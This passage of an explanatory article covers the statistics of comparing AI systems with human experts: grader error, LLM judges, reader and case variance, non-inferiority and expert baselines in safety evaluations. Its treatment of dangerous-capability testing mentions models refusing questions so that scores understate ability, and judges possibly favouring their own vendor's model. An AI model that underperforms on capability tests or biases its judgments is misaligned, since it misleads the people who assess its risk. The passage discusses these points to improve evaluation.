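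It helps to report agreement on flagged and cleared cases separately. In the example, when one reviewer flags a case, the other also flags it only 28% of the time, but when one clears a case, the other agrees 91% of the time. *Adverse events at the end of life of hospital patients*, a Dutch national study, reports 63.0% agreement on finding harm from care and 75.4% on finding none.

Kappa also needs a confidence interval. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, reviewers agreed on the cause of 78% of potentially preventable events, with a kappa of 0.5. But there were only nine such events, and the interval ran from 0 to 1.

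### What more reviewers buy

Averaging several independent reviews reduces the noise. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviews has:

reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

At a reliability of 0.25, close to that of the VA reviews, it takes 12 reviews of a death to reach 0.8. In their 2019 review, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues take 0.35 as typical, which requires eight reviews to reach 0.8 and 17 to reach 0.9, the level often recommended for high-stakes decisions. A Canadian study, *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, found a reliability of 0.14, partly because 80% of the ratings were zero. At that level, reaching 0.8 would take about 25 reviews.

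Few researchers have the resources to assign several reviewers to every case, but they need to do so only for confident verdicts on individual cases. To estimate an overall rate, they can have one person review most cases and several people review a random sample, then use the sample to estimate the random error in the reviews and correct for it. Adding reviewers won't correct a mistake that they all tend to make, such as judging the quality of care by its outcome.

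### Grading AI and human answers

When the same graders mark answers from an AI and from doctors, their random mistakes usually make the difference look smaller. Suppose graders accept 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. An AI that is right 80% of the time will score 76%, and doctors who are right 60% of the time will score 62%, so a 20-point lead shrinks to 14. Mistakes that depend on who wrote the answer are more dangerous because they can create a false lead.

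Blinding is the main protection, and researchers should check that it worked by asking graders to guess each answer's source, as the o1 study in Science did. If half the answers come from the AI, graders who cannot tell the sources apart should guess right about half the time. If they guess right on 65 of 100 answers, the blinding has probably failed.

Removing names is often not enough to hide whether a doctor or a chatbot wrote an answer. A chatbot may write four orderly paragraphs where a doctor types "PE?", meaning a possible blood clot in the lungs. The simplest remedy is to have both fill in the same form, such as a ranked list of up to five diagnoses with no explanation. A fixed limit also stops long lists from scoring higher just because they have more chances to include the right diagnosis. If the study needs full written answers, an editor can put both into one style, but a second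 person should check that the meaning has not changed.

Graders should not see the outcome either. Suppose reviewers compare a doctor's and an AI's plans for the same real patient. The chart shows what happened after the doctor's plan, but nobody tried the AI's. If the patient did badly, the doctor's plan may look worse even if the two are identical. In the Dutch abdominal pain case, adding a bad outcome cut the share of doctors who called the care adequate from 84% to 44%. Researchers can avoid this by ending the chart at the decision.

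A rubric, or written scoring rule, settles questions such as whether "pneumonia" is correct when the full answer is "pneumonia caused by Legionella". The researchers should write it before anyone sees the test answers and try it out on other cases. Even then, high agreement among graders doesn't prove that the rubric is right, because they may all be following a rule that rejects an answer most specialists would accept.

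Discussion can also make grading look more reliable than it is. Two graders who talk until they agree will report no disagreements, but another pair might settle on the opposite verdict. Hofer and colleagues (2000), cited by Manaseki-Holland and colleagues, reported that discussion between reviewers did not improve the reliability of hospital peer review. Graders should record their own scores before they talk, and researchers should calculate kappa from those scores. To measure the reliability of verdicts reached through discussion, researchers need a second pair to grade and discuss some of the same answers independently of the first.

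### AI judges

Many studies now use a language model as the grader because it can mark thousands of answers cheaply. Like a human reviewer, it sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones, so the same correction applies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. This judge overstates a system's accuracy if the true figure is below 75% and understates it if the true figure is above 75%.

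Correcting for a judge's errors can change a comparison even when the judge is good. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI judge decided whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, with 87.1% sensitivity and 96.8% specificity. The raw overlap rates were around 5% to 8% for pairs that included a human and 20% for pairs of AI reviewers. By the formula above, a raw 5% becomes about 2%, while 20% stays at 20%, so the ratio between them rises from four to about nine.

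A study that compares AI with experts should check the judge's accuracy separately on each side's answers. In this invented example, the AI and the doctors are equally accurate, but the judge is more easily fooled by the AI's wrong answers, perhaps because they are better written.

| | AI's answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Correct answers the judge accepts | 90% | 90% |
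| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 40% | 20% |
| Raw score | 70% | 62% |
| Score corrected with pooled error rates | 67% | 53% |
| Score corrected with separate error rates | 60% | 60% |

The raw scores give the AI a false lead of 8 points. If the researchers validate the judge on an even mixture of both sides' answers, they will find that it accepts 30% of wrong answers. Correcting both scores with that figure widens the false lead to 13 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this problem, which gets worse as the judge's sensitivity and specificity fall, because the correction then divides by a smaller number.

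Validating the AI judge separately for each side takes more human work. With the judge that Lee and colleagues describe and a raw score of 30%, researchers need about 200 human-graded answers to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 points, no matter how many answers the AI judge marks. Validating it for both sides would take around 400.

The people who grade those answers must not see the judge's verdicts. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labeling form displayed them. The paper acknowledges that this pulls human labelers toward the judge and so can make the judge look more accurate than it is. The paper also checked whether the judge favored a model from its own vendor, and found that the judge's bias was almost the same for that model's items (−0.041) as for the rest (−0.039).

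Lee and colleagues' correction also treats the human grades as the truth. That is reasonable if the graders only have to decide whether an answer names the disease that a biopsy found. But for a judgment such as whether better care would have saved a patient, one doctor's grade is too unreliable to validate an AI judge, so researchers would need several independent grades for each answer.

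## Sample size and statistical analysis

A study that compares AI with experts uses a sample of cases and a sample of experts. Different cases or different experts would have produced different scores. This uncertainty remains even if the graders never make a mistake, and many studies account for only the part that comes from the cases.

If 20 doctors each read the same 100 scans, the study has 2,000 answers but much less than 2,000 independent pieces of evidence. A confusing scan can mislead all 20 doctors, and a weak doctor can get dozens of scans wrong. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a result, has to reflect both. For the gap in accuracy between an AI and the average expert, with *J* readers who all read the same *N* cases, it is roughly:

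(standard error)² = *R*²/*J* + *C*²/*N* + *I*²/(*J* × *N*)

*R* is the standard deviation of the readers' true accuracy, or how much experts differ in skill. *C* measures how much the gap varies from case to case. *I* covers the interaction between readers and cases (different readers find different cases hard) along with momentary slips. The table uses invented but plausible values of 8, 40 and 35 percentage points.

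| Readers | Standard error, 100 cases | 400 cases | Unlimited cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 points | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

The last column shows only the readers' contribution to the standard error, which is 8 points divided by the square root of the number of readers. Adding cases can't reduce it. A study with two readers and a million scans would still have a standard error of 5.7 points, so its 95% confidence interval would extend at least 11 points on each side of the estimate.

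A study limited to 2,000 readings gets a more precise estimate by balancing the number of readers against the number of cases. Ten readers on 200 cases give a standard error of 3.9 points, compared with 4.2 for five readers on 400 cases and 4.5 for 20 readers on 100 cases.

### The multi-reader, multi-case design

Radiology researchers have dealt with this problem for decades by using multi-reader, multi-case studies, in which several readers interpret many cases under two or more conditions, such as with and without software. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends this design for software that marks suspicious areas on scans. It also recommends confidence intervals that account for variation among readers and cases and, where appropriate, for uncertainty about the correct answers. The guidance covers comparisons of doctors with and without the software, so it doesn't directly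 cover comparisons between doctors and an AI working alone. For generative AI devices, FDA's August discussion paper (2026) only asks for feedback on how to evaluate them before they reach the market.

The usual analysis is the Obuchowski-Rockette method, which Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, explain in detail. Researchers first calculate each reader's performance under each condition, often as an area under the curve. They then treat each of these scores as a sum:

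score = overall average + effect of the condition + reader's skill + reader × condition + error from the cases

The reader × condition term allows for some doctors benefiting more than others from one of the conditions. The errors are correlated because all the doctors read the same cases. Researchers can estimate the correlation by leaving out one case at a time and recalculating every score. The resulting confidence interval applies to similar doctors reading similar cases.

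When the same doctors read cases with and without software, differences in their general skill cancel out because each doctor is on both sides of the comparison. These differences do not cancel out when an AI is compared with doctors, so that comparison needs more readers.

Testing the AI and the experts on the same cases can partly cancel the effect of case difficulty on the comparison. In a hypothetical test of 200 cases, an AI is right on 160 and a doctor on 144. The AI alone is right on 30 cases, and the doctor alone on 14. The AI leads by 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 14.4. If they had earned the same scores on separate sets of 200 cases, the interval would be −0.3 to 16.3, which includes zero, so the lead could be due to chance.

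Pairing can help far more than this. In *Evaluating Biparametric Versus Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2024), 62 radiologists read prostate scans first without and then with an extra sequence that requires an injected contrast agent. The area under the curve was 0.853 without the sequence and 0.859 with it, each with an interval of about 0.034 on either side. But the interval for the difference (without minus with) ran only from −0.012 to 0.001. The case was unusually favorable because the readers saw the two versions one after the other and gave the same score 91% of the time.

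Two overlapping intervals therefore do not show that there is no difference. Researchers should report an interval for the difference itself, as *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends for comparisons between AI systems.

### How many readers and cases

Hillis and Schartz work through an example based on a pilot study in which five radiologists read two kinds of scan from 114 patients, 45 of whom had a torn aorta. They calculate how many cases a new study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 in the area under the curve. The study would need 134 cases with eight readers, 170 with six, and 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough. These figures are for comparing two kinds of scan, so a study of AI against doctors would need its own pilot.

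Having every reader read every case gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases, but it takes a lot of expert time. Twilt and colleagues divided their 400 cases and 62 readers into four blocks, and each reader read only the cases in their own block, which took about 6,200 readings instead of 24,800.

The total number of cases can also be misleading, because sensitivity is measured only on the diseased ones. Of those 400 men, 133 had significant cancer. If one reader caught 90% of the 133, the 95% confidence interval for that reader's sensitivity would extend about 5 percentage points either way. With 20 cancers, it would extend about 13 points.

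### What two readers can show

Suppose two doctors score 70% and 81% on a test with so many cases that each score is almost exact. Their average is 75.5%. Estimating how well similar doctors do in general also requires knowing how much their scores vary, and two scores are too few to estimate that well. The standard 95% confidence interval therefore multiplies the standard error by 12.7 instead of about 2, which gives a range from 6% to 145%. With a standard deviation of 8 points, the interval would extend about 10 points either way for five doctors and less than 4 for twenty.

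A study with two readers can still support a claim about those two people. Statisticians call this treating the readers as fixed, and the confidence interval then describes how those readers would do on similar cases. Hillis and Schartz advise it for any study with fewer than four readers. Their five-reader example needs only 126 cases this way instead of 213, but the conclusion no longer extends to other doctors. The o1 study in Science tested two internists, so it supports a claim only about those two.

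*An ensemble machine learning model based on magnetic resonance imaging features* reports too narrow an interval for its "average radiologist". Two radiologists looked for deep endometriosis, and their areas under the curve were 0.824 and 0.813. The paper combines these into an average of 0.818, with an interval of 0.79 to 0.84. But the interval for the first radiologist alone was 0.741 to 0.907, and averaging would narrow that only to about 0.76 to 0.88 even if the two radiologists' errors were completely independent. The model scored 0.938 and probably outperformed these two radiologists, but the paper has no good estimate of how an average radiologist would do.

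Cases can be fixed or sampled in the same way. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population are less certain, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark questions without differing significantly on the wider population. Researchers need to estimate accuracy on the wider population to make a claim about future patients.

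### Averaging experts who use different thresholds

Studies often average the experts' sensitivities and specificities separately, which can make the experts look worse than any of them is. This can happen when two equally skilled radiologists differ only in how cautious they are.

| | False alarms among healthy people | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to flag | 5% | 60% |
| Quick to flag | 35% | 93% |
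| Average of the two | 20% | 77% |
| Either of them, if they accepted 20% false alarms | 20% | 85% |

Both radiologists are on the same receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the sensitivity a reader can reach at each false alarm rate. Because the curve bends, the average of the two radiologists' points falls below it. An AI with 81% sensitivity at a 20% false alarm rate would beat this "average expert" by 4 points, although either radiologist could beat the AI by 4 points at the same false alarm rate.

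In *Docs are ROCs*, Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020) cite a review in which at least 70% of papers comparing people with AI used simple averages like this. They reanalyzed several famous studies by fitting a single curve to all the readers, a standard technique for combining studies of medical tests. In Esteva and colleagues' 2017 skin cancer study, the average point for 22 dermatologists was inside the AI's curve, which made the AI look better, although only four of the 22 were worse than that average. The area under the dermatologists' fitted curve was 0.97 (interval 0.96 to 0.98), against 0.94 for the AI.

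This is good evidence that averaging understated the dermatologists' performance, but weaker evidence that they outperformed the AI. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read most of their data off published graphs, and Esteva and colleagues gave no confidence interval for the AI's 0.94. A fitted curve also has to cover thresholds that none of the doctors used.

For the pneumonia system CheXNet, averaging made little difference, and the problem was too few readers. The curve fitted to the four radiologists' results had an area of 0.73, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.83, and CheXNet's 0.77 falls well within that interval. CheXNet's developers had reported a statistically significant lead on a different measure, but Oakden-Rayner and Palmer argue that such tests ignore variation among readers, which makes it too easy to get a significant result.

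The average of a group of experts sometimes represents none of them. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* compared an AI with three radiologists at detecting a bowel blockage in children. The radiologists had specificities of 55%, 87.2% and 89%. Their combined specificity was 77.1%, significantly below the AI's 81.7%, although two of the three scored above the AI. The AI's large lead in sensitivity, 81.7% against 49.7%, is more convincing.

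Researchers can also avoid the problem by having readers rate their suspicion on a scale, say from 0 to 100. Each reader then has a complete curve, and researchers can average the areas under the curves. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer dislike this because doctors do not work that way, and an unfamiliar scale may change how they read. The FDA's guidance suggests asking for the ordinary yes-or-no decision first and the rating immediately afterward, which seems a sensible compromise. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) avoids averaging by using one radiologist near the median of 12. That is fine for illustrating a theory, but a claim about radiologists in general would depend on one person.

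### Superior, or no worse

Researchers can test whether an AI is better than experts (superiority) or not worse by more than a margin they set in advance, such as 5 points (non-inferiority). They judge both from the confidence interval for the AI's score minus the experts' score.

| Interval for AI minus experts | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| +1 to +9 | Superior |
| −3 to +5 | Non-inferior, but not shown to be superior |
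| −4 to −1 | Non-inferior, though actually somewhat worse |
| −12 to +8 | Inconclusive |

The last row shows the kind of result that papers most often misreport. Because the difference is not significant, a press release says that the AI "matched" the doctors, even though it could be 12 points worse. A small enough study will usually find no significant difference, even when the true difference is large.

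*Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (2025) is a good example. It compared an AI with 68 radiologists from 40 centers on CT scans from 391 patients, 144 of them with confirmed cancer. The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 0.05 in advance and planned to test for superiority only if the AI first proved non-inferior. The area under the curve was 0.92 for the AI (interval 0.89 to 0.94) and 0.88 for the radiologists (0.85 to 0.91). The intervals overlap, but the AI and the radiologists read the same scans, and the AI was superior to the average radiologist (p = 0.001).

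By contrast, *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* calls an AI non-inferior with an area under the curve of 0.91, against 0.95 for radiologists, because it allowed a shortfall of up to 0.10. With a margin of 0.05, the lower end of the confidence interval would have had to be less than 0.01 below the estimated difference. A study of 252 patients, about 78 of them with significant cancer, would be very unlikely to produce an interval that narrow.

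The margin should depend on what the extra errors would do to patients. In breast screening, with about seven cancers per 1,000 women, a 5-percentage-point loss of sensitivity would mean about 35 more missed cancers per 100,000 women screened. That loss might be acceptable if the AI made screening available to women who would otherwise have none, but many people would refuse it if the AI only saved the hospital money. It is harder to work out how many patients a change in area under the curve would affect, so researchers should also set margins for sensitivity and specificity at the threshold they plan to use.

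Comparing the margin with differences among doctors also helps. In the study by Twilt and colleagues, the more experienced readers had an area under the curve of 0.869 with the full scan and the less experienced ones had 0.833, a gap of 3.6 points. A 5-point margin is wider than that, so an AI that was only as good as the less experienced readers could pass as non-inferior to the experts, given enough cases. Margins can also accumulate. If each new system only has to come within 5 points of the one it replaces, the third could be 15 points worse than the original doctors.

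A narrower non-inferiority margin requires a bigger study. The sample size depends on the AI's true advantage plus the margin, so in Hillis and Schartz, showing non-inferiority with a 2-point advantage and a 3-point margin takes the same number of cases as detecting a 5-point difference. If the AI is exactly as good as the experts, halving the margin takes roughly four times as many cases when there are plenty of readers.

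### Fixing the threshold in advance

Most image-reading AIs produce a score and flag a patient when it passes a threshold. Researchers should fix that threshold before they see the test answers. For example, a developer might choose a threshold that gives 90% sensitivity at one hospital but catches only 82% of cancers at a second hospital with different scanners. If the developer adjusts the threshold using the second hospital's answers, the paper will report 90%, but that figure may not hold at a third hospital, where there are no answers to adjust it with.

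Thresholds can also create differences that have little to do with skill. In *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI*, radiologists had a sensitivity of 96.0% and a specificity of 20.9%, while the AI had 91.3% and 37.2%. The areas under the curve were 0.763 for the radiologists and 0.739 for the AI, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.28). The main difference was the AI's higher threshold for flagging patients. Because 86.5% of the men in that group had significant cancer, the radiologists lost little accuracy by flagging nearly everyone.

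Some studies set the AI's threshold to match the experts. Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*, compared an AI with the same 62 radiologists who took part in the study by Twilt and colleagues. At the radiologists' average sensitivity of 89.4%, the AI raised 50.4% fewer false alarms. This probably overstates the benefit, because the radiologists' average point is subject to the averaging problem, and researchers can find the threshold that gives the AI exactly 89.4% sensitivity only after they know which patients have cancer. The areas under the curve, 0.91 for the AI and 0.86 for the radiologists, are better evidence that the AI performed better.

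### Repeated runs of the same AI

A language model can give different answers to the same question. In *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026), the average score of one model, K3, ranged from 0.245 to 0.636 over three runs on the same 200 cases. If experts had scored 0.45, a researcher who ran the model only once could have found it far worse or far better than the experts.

Researchers should run the AI several times, but they can't count every run as new evidence. An AI that always gets the same 80 of 100 cases right will give 800 correct answers out of 1,000 in ten runs. Treating those 1,000 answers as independent produces a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, when it should be 4. *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests AI agents on biological data, averages the three runs of each task, then treats its 146 tasks as the sample.

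That method works if the answers vary independently from case to case. When whole runs go well or badly, as with K3, it still understates the uncertainty. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* adds a stricter check that treats each run's average as a single observation. With only three runs per side, this check will miss many real differences, so more runs are better.

The score should also match how people would use the AI. If a clinic would run it once per patient, the relevant figure is the average over single runs. If the clinic would run it five times and take the most common answer, the researchers should test that procedure and include its cost.

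### Testing many models and reporting the best

Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 70%, the same as the experts, and make independent errors. On a test of 200 cases, the best of them will score about 76% on average. If each model has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than the experts by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.975²⁰). Real models share many errors, which lowers that figure, but reporting only the best model will still tend to exaggerate its accuracy. The same bias arises when researchers try many prompts, thresholds or groups of patients and report only the best result.

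The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests, so each of the 20 models would have to reach significance at 0.125%. Holm's method is less strict. It tests the most significant result at that threshold, the next at one-nineteenth of the allowed error rate, and so on until a result fails. Twilt and colleagues combined Holm's method with an order of tests fixed in advance. A correction works only if the researchers count everything they tried, including what they left out of the paper.

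Researchers can also choose the winner on one set of cases and compare it with the experts on another, as they should when picking the best doctors. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) does something similar with AI coding agents, keeping the best of several attempts on one dataset and scoring it on held-out data. This removes the luck from the winner's score but leaves fewer cases for the final comparison.

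A held-back test set becomes less reliable if developers keep reusing it. Even if they never train on its cases, they will keep the changes that happen to raise the score. The FDA's guidance discourages reusing test data. For companies that do reuse it, the guidance recommends a small fixed limit on how often they use each case, a log of everyone who had access, a "firewall" that lets developers see only summary results, and an audit trail that includes tests the company never reported to the agency.

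### Scores from the past

Human scores taken from earlier studies are uncertain too. Suppose an AI scores 80% on 100 cases and doctors in an earlier study scored 70% on 50 different cases, so the AI leads by 10 points. If the doctors' 70% is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the lead is about 2 to 18 points. Including the uncertainty from their 50 cases widens it to about −5 to 25 points, and variation among the doctors would widen it further. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state the uncertainty of the human baseline.

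The best historical controls are decisions that doctors made about the same patients in ordinary practice. Saha and colleagues compared their AI with such decisions as well as with a reader study, and the results differed. The AI had no advantage over the original readings of 1,000 scans, which radiologists made with the patient's history and advice from colleagues. At the same sensitivity of 96.1%, the AI's specificity was 68.9% and the radiologists' was 69.0%. According to the abstract, the study did not confirm non-inferiority, although the lower end of the interval, −4 points, is within the 5-point margin, which would normally be enough to confirm it.

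The radiologists in the reader study may have done worse because they lacked the full history and could not consult anyone. But verification bias may also make the original readings look too good, because those readings influenced which men had biopsies, though at least three years of follow-up should have limited that bias. The AI's lead over 62 radiologists in a test is therefore evidence of skill, but not a good estimate of how much the AI would improve on those hospitals' ordinary care.

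## Expert baselines in AI evaluations outside medicine

AI companies also compare their models with experts to judge how dangerous the models are. A baseline that is too high can make a dangerous model look safe, and one that is too low can do the opposite. These comparisons have many of the same problems as those in medicine, including vague descriptions of the experts, unequal conditions, borrowed scores and unreliable answer keys.

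### Why experts serve as the threshold

Readers can infer little about a model's risk from a 60% score on a biology test unless people have taken the test too. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025 after consultation with 23 experts, gives several reasons for comparing models with human experts. In chemistry and biology, the worry is that AI will let inexperienced people do dangerous work that used to require years of training. In AI research, Anthropic and OpenAI both treat a system that could automate a junior researcher's work as high risk. Expert performance also changes more slowly than the scores of the latest models. If a company compares its new model only with slightly older ones, each increase in danger can look small while the absolute danger grows.

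STREAM sets out what a company should publish about its human baseline, with a minimum and a requirement for full credit.

| | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | How many, in which fields, with what education or experience | How the company recruited them |
| Results | Suitable summary scores | Uncertainty, reasons for choosing those scores, and any differences between the human and AI tests |
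| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | What motivated people to do well, and how long they spent on a typical question |

The standard illustrates this with an invented group of 15 biologists who average 62% on the test. All have PhDs, but only two are virologists. The microbiologists in the group score 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens and 58.3% on questions about delivering them. An AI that scored 65% on every topic would beat the "experts" overall but lose to the microbiologists on modifying pathogens, the subject they know best.

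Under STREAM, a company can leave out the human baseline if it explains why, for example because export controls make recruitment impractical or because earlier models already far outperform experts. It then needs another reference point, such as a score that a panel of specialists considers worrying. STREAM covers only reporting, so a company could earn full credit for honestly describing a poor baseline.

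A fair comparison also requires the AI, like the experts, to answer as well as it can. *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next* discusses the biology tests for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which put the model in the "High" risk category but not in "Critical". It quotes OpenAI's warning that scores can understate what its models can do, because the models refuse some questions. A refusal lowers the model's score even if the model knows the answer.

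### How viewing conditions changed the winner

Benchmark developers often report much less than STREAM requires. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 reports that introduced benchmarks for answering questions about images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and 28 of those did not give the number of participants. One of the 101 reports stated a time limit, and one stated the screen resolution.

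To find out how much such details matter, Kang and colleagues had 120 people answer questions from ten of these benchmarks under four conditions. Each person saw some images for 80 milliseconds and others for as long as they liked, and read the question either before or only after the image. The researchers reduced every question to two options, so guessing would score 50%.

| | Question only after the image | Question before the image too |
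|---|---|---|
| Image shown for 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| No time limit | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Of 20 AI models, 13 beat people who had an 80-millisecond glimpse and didn't know the question in advance, but only six beat people who knew the question and had unlimited time. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, since few developers would use such a short glimpse for their human baseline. But even without a time limit, reading the question first raised people's scores by five points, and most reports don't say when participants saw the question.

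The largest discrepancy was on V*, a benchmark about small details in large images. Its published human score is 98.95%, while the people in this study reached at most 60.6%. They answered only a sample of the questions, and some details may have been too small to see on their screens. Whether a model that scored 80% outperformed humans would depend on which of these baselines was used.

### TasteVal: 24 paid researchers

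Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) took much more care over their baseline in *TasteVal*. Their benchmark, published in October 2026, tests how well a person or model designs AI experiments and interprets the results. Its eight research problems include choosing data to train a language model. The participant describes each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The Coder was always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and nobody told it whether it was working for a person or a model.

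Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers who had experience directly related to their problem and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review. At least two researchers attempted each problem. Like the models, they had 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours in total. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

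The researchers earned an average of $119 an hour and typically worked for 67 hours. None reached the 120-hour limit, so it probably did not constrain them much. A researcher's attempt cost $9,123 on average, compared with $282 for Claude Opus 5.5, the best-performing model.

The main score, the compute multiplier, is the amount of computing the best human attempt needed to reach a given result, divided by the amount the model needed to reach the same result. If the human attempt needed 40 hours of computing and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Evaluators can also compare how much the model's final result and the best expert's each improve on a deliberately weak solution.

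| | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final result, best expert = 1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 (1.01 to 1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 (0.91 to 1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 (0.94 to 1.32) |

Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best expert, but its final results were only about 14% better. A headline could accurately use either figure. The intervals for the other two models include 1, so the evidence that they beat the best experts is weaker.

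Even these intervals are too narrow for a claim about experts in general. Jaffe and Sherburn's calculation accounts for variation across problems and runs of the model, but treats the experts' results as exact. With an average of three people per problem, a different group of experts could have produced a noticeably different baseline.

The experts also had to get used to the setup. In the best human attempts, an automated monitor rejected about six of the 49 proposed experiments, mostly because the descriptions were too vague for the Coder. For Opus 5.5, it rejected about one in 45. Across all the human attempts, the rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten. Rejected experiments used no computing time, so they probably had little effect on the experts' main score, but a practice problem would have been an easy precaution.

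The problems are also tidier than most research, because participants can check their progress against a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier for the older Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. No experts tried this version, so the 0.54 compares a model that couldn't see its score with people who could. It doesn't show that experts are better at messy problems.

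### The average expert or the best one

Taking the best attempt at each problem raises the human baseline even if all the experts are equally skilled. Suppose each attempt is equally likely to score 40 or 60. Two attempts then have four equally likely outcomes.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 60 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
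| Average of the four | | 50 | 55 |

Suppose expert attempts average 50, the best of two averages 55, and the best of three averages 57.5. An AI that averages 53 beats the average expert but loses to the best of two. An AI exactly as good as the experts would appear 5 or 7.5 points worse than them. TasteVal compares the best human attempt with the average of six runs per model, which favors the humans and makes Opus 5.5's lead more convincing.

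The experts' average result is the right baseline for a claim that AI can replace a typical expert, but their best attempt is a better baseline for a claim that AI exceeds what a group of experts can achieve. This is especially true in research, where a laboratory can try several approaches and keep the one that works. If the laboratory would use AI the same way, researchers should compare the best AI attempt with the best expert attempt, using the same number of attempts for each.

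Companies can abuse the choice of expert baseline in safety decisions. A claim that a model is superhuman should have to meet a high baseline, but the same baseline makes it easier to claim that a model is safe because it performs below experts. For that safety claim, the average expert is a more cautious baseline, and a weaker but still dangerous expert might be more cautious still.

When models improve quickly, though, the choice of expert baseline may shift a warning by only a few months. On TasteVal, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the best expert had been twice as efficient, Opus 5.5's multiplier would be about 1.15, and models would have passed the experts roughly three months later.

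### Baselines borrowed from earlier studies

*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) has AI agents complete ten psychology and economics experiments in a web browser, with tasks such as spotting phishing emails or remembering pictures. For 24 of its 31 accuracy measures, the researchers calculated the human baseline from data released with the original studies. No human participants have yet completed CogArena's own versions of the tasks.

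These are historical controls, like those in the o1 study, except that the earlier participants did similar tasks, not identical ones. Even small differences between tasks can change an agent's score. CogArena measures how many standard deviations an agent is above or below the human average, then converts that to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is average. Suppose people averaged 70% in the original study but would average 60% on the browser version, with a standard deviation of 10 points in both. An agent that gets 65% would score 0.31 against the old baseline and 0.69 against a new one.

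Some test conditions differed between the agents and people. The researchers switched off the response deadlines for the agents, which took up to ten times as long as people to respond. In a task about the direction of moving dots, the agents worked from still screenshots, which show no motion. The four models in the main comparison were also inexpensive, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the best AI would perform. Fernandez and colleagues make no claim about how the agents compare with people on CogArena itself, and their first priority for the next version is to collect human results.

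### When experts' preferences are the answer key

For some tasks, the only available answer is what experts prefer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better, a skill it would need to take over safety research. The experts were ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

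At first, when one researcher preferred a proposal to another, researchers from the other pair shared that preference only 53% of the time, about what coin flips would give. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that one such researcher scored at least two points apart. The test treats that researcher's preference as the right answer, and other researchers agree with it an estimated 77% of the time. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%.

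The 77% is often easy to misread as the experts' accuracy. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and researchers make independent mistakes, two researchers who are each right with probability *q* will agree with probability:

agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

For 77% agreement, *q* is about 87%. A perfect judge would score 87% on the test, because the answer key is wrong 13% of the time. But the answers come from confident researchers, so they may be more reliable than the other researchers' views. If the answer key is right 95% of the time, the other researchers need to be right only 80% of the time to produce 77% agreement, and a perfect judge would score 95%. We can't tell from the data which case holds. If the researchers share mistaken beliefs, a better judge could score below 77%.

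Some pairs may have no right answer. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, which discussion can fix. Another 21% arose because researchers weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A model that disagrees with the answer key on such a pair is weighting these criteria differently and doesn't necessarily have worse judgment. TasteVal avoids this problem by running the experiments and measuring the results.

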